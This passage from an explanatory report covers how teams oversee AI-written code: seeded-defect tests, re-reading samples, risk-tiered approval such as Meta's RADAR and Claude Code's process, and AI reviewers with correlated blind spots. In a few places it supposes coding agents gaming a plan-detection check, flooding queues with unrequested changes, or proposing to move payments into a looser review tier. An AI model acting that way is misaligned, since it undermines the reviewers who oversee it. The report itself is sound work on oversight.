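The share of changes that reviewers send back or reject falls when reviewers stop looking, but also when the agents get better. The shop can partly separate these causes by assigning similar changes to reviewers at random. If one reviewer asks for corrections to 18 of 100 changes and another to 2 of 100, differences in the code probably don't explain the gap. The first reviewer may just be fussy, so somebody has to check whether the corrections fixed real problems. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend checking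 afterwards whether reviewers were able to change the outcome. A team that merges changes over its reviewers' objections can have a high rejection rate and no effective review.

The age of the oldest unread change can reveal a problem that the average wait obscures. If most of the shop's changes get through in a day but one has been open for six weeks, perhaps nobody feels able to judge it, or its author may have abandoned it. Reviewers can easily improve this measure by approving the old change unread, so the team should check how the oldest changes leave the queue.

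### Tracing defects back to their review

Defects found later are better evidence, because they show what reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company takes a random sample of AI-generated work and tracks what happens to it. The sample could include pull requests, analyses of experiments, and logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, the company records what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, what defects it contained, and how severe they were. It also records whether each defect was found during review, between review and release, or after release. The company then reports the share of items with defects, broken down by severity and by level of review, and the time until discovery, broken down by severity.

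Comparing levels of review can be badly misleading, because teams read the riskiest work most carefully. The invented results below cover about three months of the shop's changes and show how many were found to have a serious defect within 90 days of release.

| Type of change | Read carefully | Glanced at |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and refunds | 12 of 180 (6.7%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Everything else | 0 of 20 (0%) | 13 of 780 (1.7%) |
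| All changes | 12 of 200 (6%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |

Within each type of change, the careful readers let fewer defects through, although the bottom row makes careful reading appear to triple the defect rate. The shop should therefore compare similar changes, and ideally choose at random which of them get a closer reading.

Without the fixed 90-day period, last week's changes would look better than last year's only because nobody has had time to find their faults. Even with it, the shop counts only the defects that tests reveal or that customers or later readers notice. Chan and colleagues warn that such checks may catch human errors better than AI errors. They also expect disputes over what counts as a defect in research, and over who wrote work that people and AI produced together. Of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, this one takes the most effort.

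### Planting known defects

A seeded defect is an error that someone plants in work under review and removes before release. The team can measure the catch rate directly because it knows how many errors were planted.

Suppose a senior developer at the shop who isn't reviewing that week collects real faults that the team has fixed in the past, such as the refund that ignored vouchers. Twice a week for 20 weeks, the developer puts a fault of this kind into a copy of a genuine pull request. Reviewers find 26 of the 40, a catch rate of 65%. Because 40 is a small sample, the true rate could be quite different. The simplest 95% interval is

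*65% ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40) = 65% ± 15 percentage points*

The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from roughly 50% to 78%. If the shop's 80 weekly changes contain eight serious defects, reviewers who read every change will miss about 1.8 to 4 of the defects each week.

The result is precise enough to rule out a catch rate of 13.6%, but not to show a gradual decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 50%, the shop would need about 170 seeded defects in each of two rounds. The shop also can't rank its six reviewers, because each sees only about seven of the seeded defects, and a reviewer who finds four of seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 25% to 84%.

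The average can hide a large difference between kinds of fault. Suppose 20 of the faults were visible in the changed lines and reviewers caught 18 of them (90%), while the other 20 depended on code elsewhere, like the voucher fault, and reviewers caught 8 (40%). Even with samples this small, the confidence intervals don't overlap. A team that plants only faults visible in the changed lines, such as misplaced minus signs, will overestimate how well it reviews.

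Planting too many faults also distorts the result, because it makes errors more common. The shop would expect about 160 real defects over the 20 weeks, so planting 40 more raises the total by a quarter. If its agents were good enough that it expected only ten, the same 40 would make faults five times as common, and reviewers would probably catch a larger share than usual. In that case, the shop should spread the planted faults over a longer period, as Evans and colleagues did.

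### Whether planted errors also improve review

Some employers plant targets partly to keep people alert. In many countries, airport scanners insert fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, and screeners who detect one are immediately notified that it was not real (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

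In their own experiments, they had students look for rare letters, planted targets in some trials, and gave feedback afterward. In one experiment, the share of real targets that students found rose from 68% to 75.6%. But when students had to look for two letters and only one was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other. If this carries over to code, planting voucher faults may help reviewers find similar pricing errors but not a security hole.

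Chen and Howe (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared two people reading every image with one person reading each image plus many planted targets, for the same total workload. In the version with more realistic images, the planted targets led participants to find more of the real ones but also to raise more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell real targets from false alarms. They advised against a clinical trial. For the shop, a false alarm takes up some of an author's time, which may be acceptable when the change handles money. Two trained readers are also a demanding comparison, since many teams have only one reviewer per change.

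### Keeping the test safe and fair

A planted fault that reaches customers is worse than no test. The shop should put the fault only in a copy of the change that nobody can merge, and someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of all current planted faults. Once the reviewer has decided, the system reveals the fault and presents the clean version for a separate decision. An automatic check should block any release that contains a fault on the list. The shop should avoid running tests on emergency fixes, because a reviewer's mistake or delay there could do real damage. Coding agents should not have access to the copies, because they might reproduce the fault in other work.

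Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, though not where. Chen and Howe told their participants in advance because they thought a hospital could not deceive its radiologists about this, and telling programmers seems right too. Reviewers who discover the practice by accident may take every odd line for a trap, or suspect colleagues who made an honest mistake. Human authors should agree before the team plants a fault in their work, since the reviewer may otherwise blame them for it.

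The results of planting faulty changes, like those of comprehension audits, should stay out of performance reviews. Seven faults per person are too few to judge anyone by, and reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to warn each other about the planted changes. The shop should report the results for the whole team and tell each reviewer privately what they missed.

### Re-reading a random sample

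Planted faults show how well reviewers find known kinds of error. To estimate how many unknown ones get past them, the team can ask an expert to re-read a random sample of approved changes. If the expert reads 100 and finds no serious defects, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 3%, because if 3% of all approved changes were defective, a random 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). When the sample is clean, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of changes read, so the team would need 300 clean changes to bring it down to 1%. At 80 changes a week, a rate of 3% would mean about 125 defective changes a year. If the expert finds three defects in the 100, the best estimate is 3%, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 8.5%.

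The calculation assumes that the expert misses nothing. If the expert finds only 80% of serious defects, the limit after 100 clean results rises from 3% to about 3.7%. The low-prevalence effect applies to experts too, and they know that somebody has already approved the code. The shop can reduce both problems by hiding the first reviewer's comments and mixing in ten changes with known faults, which also give a rough estimate of how often the expert misses defects. At 30 minutes each, 110 changes take 55 hours, more than the whole team spends on review in a week, so the shop might spread the work over a quarter.

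The two tests are most useful together. Suppose re-reading finds two serious defects per 100 approved changes, and reviewers catch 65% of seeded defects. If real defects are about as hard to find as the seeded ones, the changes contained about 5.7 serious defects per 100 before review, and reviewers removed about 3.7 of them. If reviewers caught only 10% of seeded defects, the changes would have contained about 2.2 serious defects per 100, and reviewers would have removed about 0.2.

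## Deciding what a person must read

The overloaded online shop receives about 109 changes a week. Reading them all carefully would take 86 hours, but its reviewers have only 48. If the shop doesn't choose which changes people read, tired reviewers will choose for it by skimming. It can accept less work, require more of authors, make changes smaller, sort them by risk, and then pay for enough time to read what remains. That order makes sense because each step leaves less for the later ones.

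### Accepting less work

Refusing a change takes a reviewer almost no time, and an unmerged change can't break anything. The database project SQLite doesn't accept code written by agents, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quotes. Its developers will read a short, well-written pull request as a demonstration of an idea, but then write the code themselves.

Few projects go that far. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

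A project that refuses work also loses good work, and newcomers may suffer most. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which researchers estimated that pressure from AI contributions lowered one-time contributors' merge rate by 18%. Bans are also hard to enforce, because reviewers rarely know who or what wrote each line, and contributors who expect a refusal may not mention that they used AI.

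An easier option is to refuse work that nobody asked for. A company could require every pull request to include the name of the person who wanted the change and the problem it solves. That would stop agents from filling the queue with small improvements they chose themselves, though someone can always invent a request to get a change in.

### Making authors check and explain first

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and checking that an author leaves to the reviewer. The practitioners they surveyed wanted an accountable author, a change with a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and testing beyond the automatic checks.

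For the shop's tax fix, the developer who assigned the bug to the agent would have to try the new code on a few unusual orders, such as one with a voucher, before requesting a review. That developer knows what the fix was for, and the shop has more people who can do this check than people who can review refunds. But twenty minutes of checking on each of 109 changes would add up to 36 hours a week, and managers who adopted agents to save developers' time may not want to spend those hours on checking.

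An author can also meet the requirement without doing the work. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after criticism if its description included a plan. They detected plans by searching for phrases such as "steps:". If a team started rejecting pull requests without a plan, its agents would soon put one in every description, and reviewers would no longer learn anything from it. It is harder for an author to fake an answer to a question a reviewer asks live.

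InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era* (2026) describes a method for difficult changes suggested by Artie Shevchenko, a speaker at a software conference. The developer writes a rough version by hand and gives it to the AI with a specification. The AI proposes improvements, and the developer reviews each one separately. Having written the rough version, the developer understands the problem well enough to judge them. The method gives up much of the speed that agents offer, so it suits complex work such as a new refund system better than small changes such as a new button.

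### Making changes smaller

In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that the amount of code at Salesforce, a business software company, had grown by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest pull requests should have increased as they grew, but it levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with the changes.

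The direct response is to limit the size of each change. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging agents' pull requests that add more than 500 lines, with exceptions for large reorganisations of code that must happen in one step. The limit fails when an agent splits one large change into ten pieces that nobody reads together, because a fault may lie in how the pieces interact.

Salesforce instead redesigned how it presents large code changes. Its system, Prizm, groups the altered code by purpose, so a new feature's server code and its screens appear together even if they are in distant files. It adds background from earlier pull requests, past defects and the original request, and marks the parts that look risky. A full analysis can take five minutes, so it runs before the reviewer starts.

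This should help with a change whose parts are scattered. It would help less with the voucher fault, because the code the reviewer needed to see was not part of the change, unless Prizm found a similar past defect. Appajodu and Boyapati describe early use by Salesforce teams as a success but give no figures on whether reviewers catch more defects.

### Sorting by risk

Sorting changes by risk lets people focus their reading on those that could do the most harm. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues for this because, if people must read every line, a company can produce only as much code as they can read. A high-risk change might need security checks, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a correction to the documentation needs far less.

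The simplest method sorts changes by the files they touch. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool in which a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository, for example two for billing code and one for sample data used in tests. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. The tool can also use the size of a change or an AI model's judgement of its risk.

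Sorting by file is easy to understand and audit, but it misses changes to one part of the code that cause harm in another. A developer who changes how the shop's catalogue rounds prices may alter refunds without touching the refund module. An AI classifier that reads the change might detect the effect on refunds, but it isn't certain to.

A policy's wording can also mislead the people who rely on it. In Claude Approvals, the author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires two people may provide only one independent reviewer, and a rule that requires one may provide none. If GitHub separately requires one approval, the AI's approval can satisfy that requirement. A manager should test such a policy by submitting a harmless change and seeing who has to review it before it merges.

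### Predicted effort and predicted harm

A team could also use a statistical model to choose what people read. Dao and colleagues built one from 33,707 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 public repositories. It uses only information available when the pull request opens, such as the number of lines and files, the types of file and whether the description contains a plan.

A high-effort pull request here means one in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. A team that read only the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would catch 69% of the high-effort ones, compared with 20% if it chose at random. Given a random high-effort pull request and a random other one, the model ranks the high-effort one higher 96% of the time. That figure fell to 83% in repositories the model wasn't trained on.

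Much of this success comes from recognising big changes. Size alone scored 93% in the first test, but only 65% in unfamiliar repositories. The wording of the description scored 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The study measures effort by how much people wrote about a change, not by how much damage the change could do. A 900-line rewrite of the help pages may attract 40 comments about wording. The voucher fault was in a single line that looked correct, so it would probably have attracted no comments, and the model would have ranked it near the bottom.

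Suppose 20 of 100 changes are high-effort and five would cause serious harm, but only two of those five are high-effort. If the team reads the 20 changes that the model ranks highest, it reads about 14 high-effort changes and six others. On average, those 20 include only 1.6 of the five harmful changes, so about two-thirds of the harmful changes go unread even though the model predicts effort as well as claimed.

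The model may also rate a change as low-effort because reviewers neglected similar changes in the past. A change that nobody looked at has no comments, so it counts as low-effort however bad it was. In Dao and colleagues' data, people merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute of their creation, and half of these altered at least 68 lines. Even at 500 lines an hour, the limit recommended after the Cisco study, 68 lines take about eight minutes to read. Some developers may have read the code in the agent's own program first. Dao and colleagues treat these quick merges as a sign that agents do narrow tasks well, but the merges could equally be a sign that nobody checked the code.

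Predicted effort is still useful for planning. A team can reserve an afternoon for a change that will need long discussion, or return a sprawling one before anyone starts reviewing it. Dao and colleagues recommend returning sprawling changes this way and closing pull requests after 14 days without progress. But to decide which changes are safe to leave unread, a team needs to predict harm.

### Meta's risk score

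Meta has enough data to make such a prediction. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and lines per human-merged change by 106%. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

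Meta's response was a system called RADAR, which decides which changes can merge without a person. An AI-written change has to pass several checks in turn:

1. **Source.** Many of these changes come from a runbook, a standing prompt for one kind of task such as deleting unused code. The runbook must have caused no production incident in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes.
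2. **Exclusions.** Open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law and anything that already needs extra review go to people.
3. **Risk score.** A model trained to predict production incidents ranks every change. By default only the safest 20% can continue, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a good record.
4. **AI review.** An AI reviewer has to classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

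The change then merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. For code written by people, only the safest 5% of changes qualify by default.

In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the ones that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But the score does not flag the other 40% of incident-causing changes, so a score like this can't be the only check.

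By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. People reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. But RADAR is designed to select safe changes, which would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The comparison therefore shows that Meta is good at picking safe changes, not that RADAR reviews them as well as a person would. Meta could test that by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

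Adams and colleagues add that experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means a person would have missed them too. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A duration cannot fall by more than 100%, so this may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Changes spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review.

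The thresholds can loosen over time. Meta raised one cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues saw no sign of harm, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. One organisation within Meta set its threshold so loosely that the risk score no longer blocked AI-written changes, leaving most of the screening to the AI reviewer. Adams and colleagues leave the long-term effect on backlogs and escaped defects to future research, so it isn't yet clear that reviewers spent the time they saved on riskier changes.

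The shop can copy the exclusions, the daily limits and the rule that a source loses its privileges after it causes an incident. It can't copy the risk score, because it merges fewer than 6,000 changes a year and perhaps a dozen cause an incident, which is too few to train a model.

### The Claude Code team

AI writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team has handed most of the reading to machines. Every pull request goes through automated tests, an AI review and a separate security review. A classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

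A person must always review some parts of the code. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary, lists billing, the program that automatically updates users' copies, and the files that control the automatic tests. It also says that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, includes the agent's system prompt among the critical areas where designated owners must approve changes. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, the team's director of engineering, wants specialists to review security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system.

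InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) calls this "risk-based human approval". The team requires much less human approval outside the critical areas, and its goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, in which case no other person has read the change.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The coding model may also have improved over the summer. The revert figures exclude faults that nobody has noticed or that the team fixed with a further change. Anthropic sells the tools it describes, so it benefits if customers believe the method works.

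The team does judge its policy sensibly. It tracks how much time people spend on review, but if reverts or incidents rise, it concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team also told the AI reviewer to stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change, according to paddo.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, describes how people elsewhere at Anthropic check a sample of AI's approvals, taking more from riskier code. Clinton also cites the customer-service company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. That is encouraging, but people presumably still reviewed most of the other 81%.

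Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives customers more cautious advice. It recommends a set-up in which an AI reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change, and a code owner still has to approve the change.

### Rules for the shop

The table shows how the shop might sort its work. It assumes that the shop also trains a model that flags suspicious refund claims.

| Risk tier | Who approves | What the author must supply | Decision due |
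|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and page text, except prices and legal terms | AI review and automatic checks; a person reads one in ten after merging | The original request and a preview of the page | Sample read within 5 working days |
| Ordinary features | One person who knows the module and didn't request the change | The reason for the approach, one unusual case tried by hand, and a way to switch the feature off | 2 working days |
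| Access control and payments | Two people who didn't request the change, at least one of whom has passed the reviewer's test for the module | The same, plus three predicted results checked on test orders and a plan for correcting wrong charges | 3 working days |
| Model training and evaluation code, and agents' own instructions | Two people who didn't request the change, one of whom can explain the experiment to a colleague | Results on a held-out test, a list of the data used, and a result that would have counted against the change | 5 working days |

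A held-out test uses only items that played no part in producing or selecting the change. The shop needs this test in the last tier because a flaw in the evaluation code can make a bad fraud model look good, and all later decisions about the model will then rest on a false score. Agents' instructions also belong in that tier, since one sentence in them can affect everything the agents do afterwards.

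A change that touches several tiers follows the strictest rule. The file that contains these rules should be in the last tier, or an agent could propose moving payments to the first tier. When a deadline passes, the change goes to a named manager, who has to find a reviewer or send it back. The change must never merge because time has run out.

Authors will be tempted to describe risky work as ordinary, since ordinary work gets through review faster. The shop should sort changes automatically by file, let reviewers move a change to a stricter tier but not a looser one, and include some low-tier changes when it re-reads approved work. If the person who samples documentation changes finds one that altered prices, the sorting has failed, even if the new prices were correct.

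### Paying for the time

Sorting changes by risk doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose the shop's 109 weekly changes consist of 30 to documentation, 60 ordinary features, 14 to access control or payments, and 5 to model code. If one person reads each change, and the riskier ones take longer, review takes the 86 hours that the shop can't spare. Under the rules in the table, it would take 111 hours. The shop would save almost 7 hours on documentation but spend another 31 on second readers for the two riskiest tiers.

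So the shop should use the earlier remedies first. Suppose it refuses unrequested work, which cuts the total to 90, and shortens changes by about a third, which cuts the reading time for each by about a quarter.

| Risk tier | Changes a week | Minutes per reader | Readers per change | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 25 | 11 | 1 for every tenth change | 0.5 |
| Ordinary features | 50 | 36 | 1 | 30 |
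| Access control and payments | 11 | 68 | 2 | 25 |
| Model code and agents' instructions | 4 | 90 | 2 | 12 |

The total is about 67 hours. To leave some slack, the shop would need ten reviewers with eight reserved hours each, instead of its current six. If it won't pay for more reviewers, it could let half the ordinary features merge after AI review alone and have a person read one in ten of those afterwards. Review would then take 54 hours, which eight reviewers could handle. Meta and the Claude Code team have made this choice. The shop should make it openly, starting with features it can switch off at once.

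Reserving hours for review works only if managers treat those hours as work. The time should be in the calendar and count toward each person's workload, and a reviewer who spends a day on a payment change shouldn't look less productive than a colleague who merged five features. Shevchenko told InfoQ that each person has their own limit, beyond which the fatigue from each extra review grows quickly. Reviewers will therefore probably read better in eight hours spread over four mornings than in a whole Friday.

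### When to stop new submissions

A plan based on averages will fail some weeks, so the shop also needs a backup rule. When the oldest unreviewed change in a tier passes a set age, agents start no new work in that tier until reviewers clear the queue.

Suppose agents submit ten ordinary features a day, reviewers can handle eight, and the limit on waiting is three working days. The backlog grows by two a day. If reviewers take the oldest change first, the oldest one reaches the limit after 15 working days, when 30 are waiting. Submissions then stop, and reviewers clear the 30 in just under four days. Over the full cycle of nearly 19 days, agents submit 150 changes, an average of eight a day, which is the number reviewers can handle.

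The limit on the age of waiting changes works better than a limit on their number, because it also catches a single difficult change that everyone avoids while the rest of the queue moves. It has to stop agents from starting work, not just from submitting it. Otherwise they will keep writing code during the pause and submit it all when the queue reopens.

The rule will be unpopular because it stops visible work over a shortage that many people can't see. Managers will want exceptions, and emergency fixes need one, but a second person should confirm each emergency and the shop should count how many it declares. Reviewers will also feel pressure to approve the oldest change unread so that work can restart. If approvals speed up sharply just before a pause would begin, the team should re-read some of them. Frequent pauses mean that the shop has too few reviewers or accepts too much work, and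 raising the age limit would not fix either problem.

### Whether a person should read everything

All these arrangements let some code merge without a person reading it, which the Debian and OWASP guidelines don't allow. StrongDM takes the opposite position to those guidelines and bars people from writing or reviewing its code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). People write specifications and scenarios that describe how the software should behave. Agents then write code, run it against these descriptions and revise it until it passes.

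The best argument against universal review is that reading code was never a very good way to find out whether software works. Willison (2026) argued that there have always been better checks than reading every line. Osmani, Lunt and Wang call whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. On this view, an hour spent writing a test that places an order with a voucher is worth more than an hour reading the refund module, because the test will run again on every later change.

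There is evidence for part of StrongDM's case against human code review. In Bacchelli and Bird's study at Microsoft, only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and people in the Java experiment missed a third of the errors in code they hadn't seen before. Meta and the Claude Code team both report few problems with code that merged with less human review. But they still had people review their riskiest code, so their results support selective review rather than a complete ban.

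Defenders of universal review can reply that a person may know something that is missing from both the code and the tests. If a specification omits vouchers, the agents' code and tests will match, but both will be wrong. A reviewer who remembers vouchers can catch the mistake, and so can a person who reads the specification closely. StrongDM's method therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the scenarios.

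Their other main argument is about responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that StrongDM builds security infrastructure, and argues that its approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does. It adds that existing regulation isn't prepared for this. A rule that a person must approve every change at least identifies someone as responsible. But if that person had no time to read the change, they can be blamed for it even though their approval made it no safer.

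People also learn from reviewing code, and they lose that chance when review stops. In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer describes a team that now needs only an AI's approval to merge. The developer had used reviews to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system and was a little sad about the change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the code. Shevchenko also worries about this loss of understanding, but he would let a module's owners merge their own changes after AI review alone. He thinks this works only in small teams where most people are owners, because otherwise the few owners spend nearly all their time reviewing everyone else's code.

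The evidence that universal human review prevents harm is weaker than the policy's popularity suggests. Many projects require human involvement, which shows that maintainers want it but not that it works. A fair test would take similar changes, randomly choose which ones a person reads, and count the serious faults that reach users in each group. Neither advocates nor critics rely on such a test.

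People disagree partly because they build different things. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani compares a developer whose side project has a dozen users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old business system, and says that most advice comes from one of them telling the other how to work. How easily a team can undo a mistake matters at least as much. The shop can switch off a faulty recommendation panel within minutes and lose very little. If a change exposes customers' addresses, reverting the code won't make the data private again, so a person should read that change before it merges, even if AI review has found nothing wrong.

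## Using AI to review the work of AI

The online shop's rules let an AI reviewer approve changes to documentation, and a shop short of human reviewers might also let it approve half the ordinary features. The risk depends on how many defects the AI reviewer finds and whether it misses the same defects as the agent that wrote the code.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer sends the changed lines to a language model once and posts the reply. More elaborate ones work in stages. Anthropic's Code Review, announced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), starts several agents when a pull request opens, and they look for bugs in parallel. The agents then try to verify each suspected bug, discard the false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The pull request's author receives a summary and comments on particular lines. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter, each comment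 is labeled as a bug to fix before merging, a minor issue, or a bug that predates the change.

When agents review the shop's tax fix, one might suspect that the code rounds tax wrongly, and another that refunds ignore vouchers. If an agent then tests both cases, it will find that the rounding is correct and drop that comment. It will also find that a customer who bought a jacket for €60 with a voucher gets a refund of €120, and report a serious bug. But the agents will catch this bug only if one of them thinks of vouchers and opens the checkout code, which isn't part of the pull request.

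An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, according to Anthropic. At $20 each, reviews of the shop's 109 changes would cost about $2,200 a week.

Anthropic's tool only advises, and a person still has to approve the change. GitHub's reviewer can approve changes itself if an administrator allows it. Suppose 100 changes contain ten serious defects, people catch 60% of them, an AI reviewer catches a third, and the two miss defects independently. Four defects escape if people review without AI, and about 6.7 escape if the AI approves changes alone. If the AI advises people who read as carefully as before, about 2.7 escape. But if people relax because the tool has already reviewed the changes, and their catch rate falls to 40%, four escape, the same number as without AI.

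There are signs that people review less carefully once an AI has checked the work. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, before and after AI reviewers arrived. It looks closely at reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents. In 75% to 95% of these, the agents inspected the code and a person then added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. Some of these people may have read the code without saying so, but any who relied on the agent's summary were approving the change on the AI's judgment.

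In two of the three groups of projects, these reviews were faster than human-only reviews but scored no better on quality. Zhong and colleagues judged quality by warning signs such as very large changes and decisions that took more than two days. Between 69% and 76% of human-only reviews had at least one such sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. A tool that reviews everything will always trigger that sign, so the difference is weak evidence that AI made the reviews worse.

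### How many defects it finds

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly every pull request, and says the share with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The tool found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

These figures come from the seller, and they measure comments rather than defects. Engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it, so the rate of false alarms could be higher than 1%. The figures also leave out the bugs the tool missed. Counting those requires a set of changes whose bugs are already known.

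In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built such a set from bugs in 11 open-source Python projects. They traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, then gave 174 of these cases to AI reviewers. The best reviewers found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged this tool by reading its comments would probably be pleased with it and might never notice how many bugs it missed.

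All four models tested caught a larger share of bugs when they criticised and revised their own reviews, with gains of 3 to 13 percentage points. With this method, the two strongest models found 46% and 49% of the most serious bugs, but only about 26% of the moderately serious ones.

Every bug in this benchmark had already been merged, so anyone who reviewed the change at the time had missed it. A tool that finds a third of such bugs would be a valuable second reader, even though people found two-thirds of the errors in unfamiliar code in the Java experiment. But the benchmark was made easier because Pereira and colleagues left out bugs that an AI model judged undetectable from the code, and the rest had been public long enough for models to have seen the fixes in training. However, the strongest model they tested, GPT-5.2, is several releases old, so the best current reviewers may find more.

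In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight AI models read the changed lines of 350 pull requests and found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Some of those issues were probably matters of taste, so not every missed issue was a bug.

All eight models did worse when Kumar also gave them the surrounding code, and worse still when he added more context. That is discouraging for the shop, because nobody can find the voucher fault without seeing the checkout code. A reviewer that searches for the code it needs might do better than one that receives everything at once, but Kumar decided in advance what the models would see, so he didn't test this.

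An AI reviewer can find more bugs by reporting everything that looks suspicious, but then people have to sort through the false alarms. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues found in *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of their benchmark, that tools designed to find every hidden issue can bury the real ones among false alarms. In the later version, the two best reviewers caught almost the same share of bugs, but one's share of useful comments was 17 points lower than the other's.

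Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 7,416 comments that automated reviewers had left on agents' pull requests. The more comments a pull request had, the less relevant they were on average and the longer it took to merge. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2, and difficult changes may attract more comments and take longer anyway. A team that wants its developers to keep reading the comments should still limit how many a tool can post.

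Claims about speed need particular care. Jellyfish switched on Bugbot, an AI reviewer from the company behind Cursor, for 18 of its engineers and reported that their throughput more than doubled, from 11.4 pull requests each to 23.9 over about two months. But the average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268, so on those figures each engineer submitted about 62% less code. The engineers didn't do twice as much work, but the change may well be an improvement because smaller pull requests are easier to review.

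Jellyfish compared the same people before and after, with no control group, so anything else that changed in the summer of 2025 could have contributed. It later compared the 18 users with 54 colleagues who didn't use the tool, but the two groups may have differed from the start. The users' changes took a median of 17.8 hours to complete, against 5.5 for their colleagues'. At Microsoft, Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI review more had an easier time keeping up.

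### When two reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are unrelated, both of them miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere between:

*share missed by both = m² + s × m × (1 − m)*

Here m is the share of errors each reviewer misses, and s is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

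*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models that labelled the same pieces of text. With that correlation, the two reviewers would both miss about 10% of defects, two and a half times as many as independent reviewers would. A second formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

*effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × s)*

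These nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no vote among them could have given the right answer on those items. Nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

This could happen at the shop. The agent that wrote the tax fix assumed that the customer had paid the catalogue price, and a reviewer built on the same model may make the same assumption.

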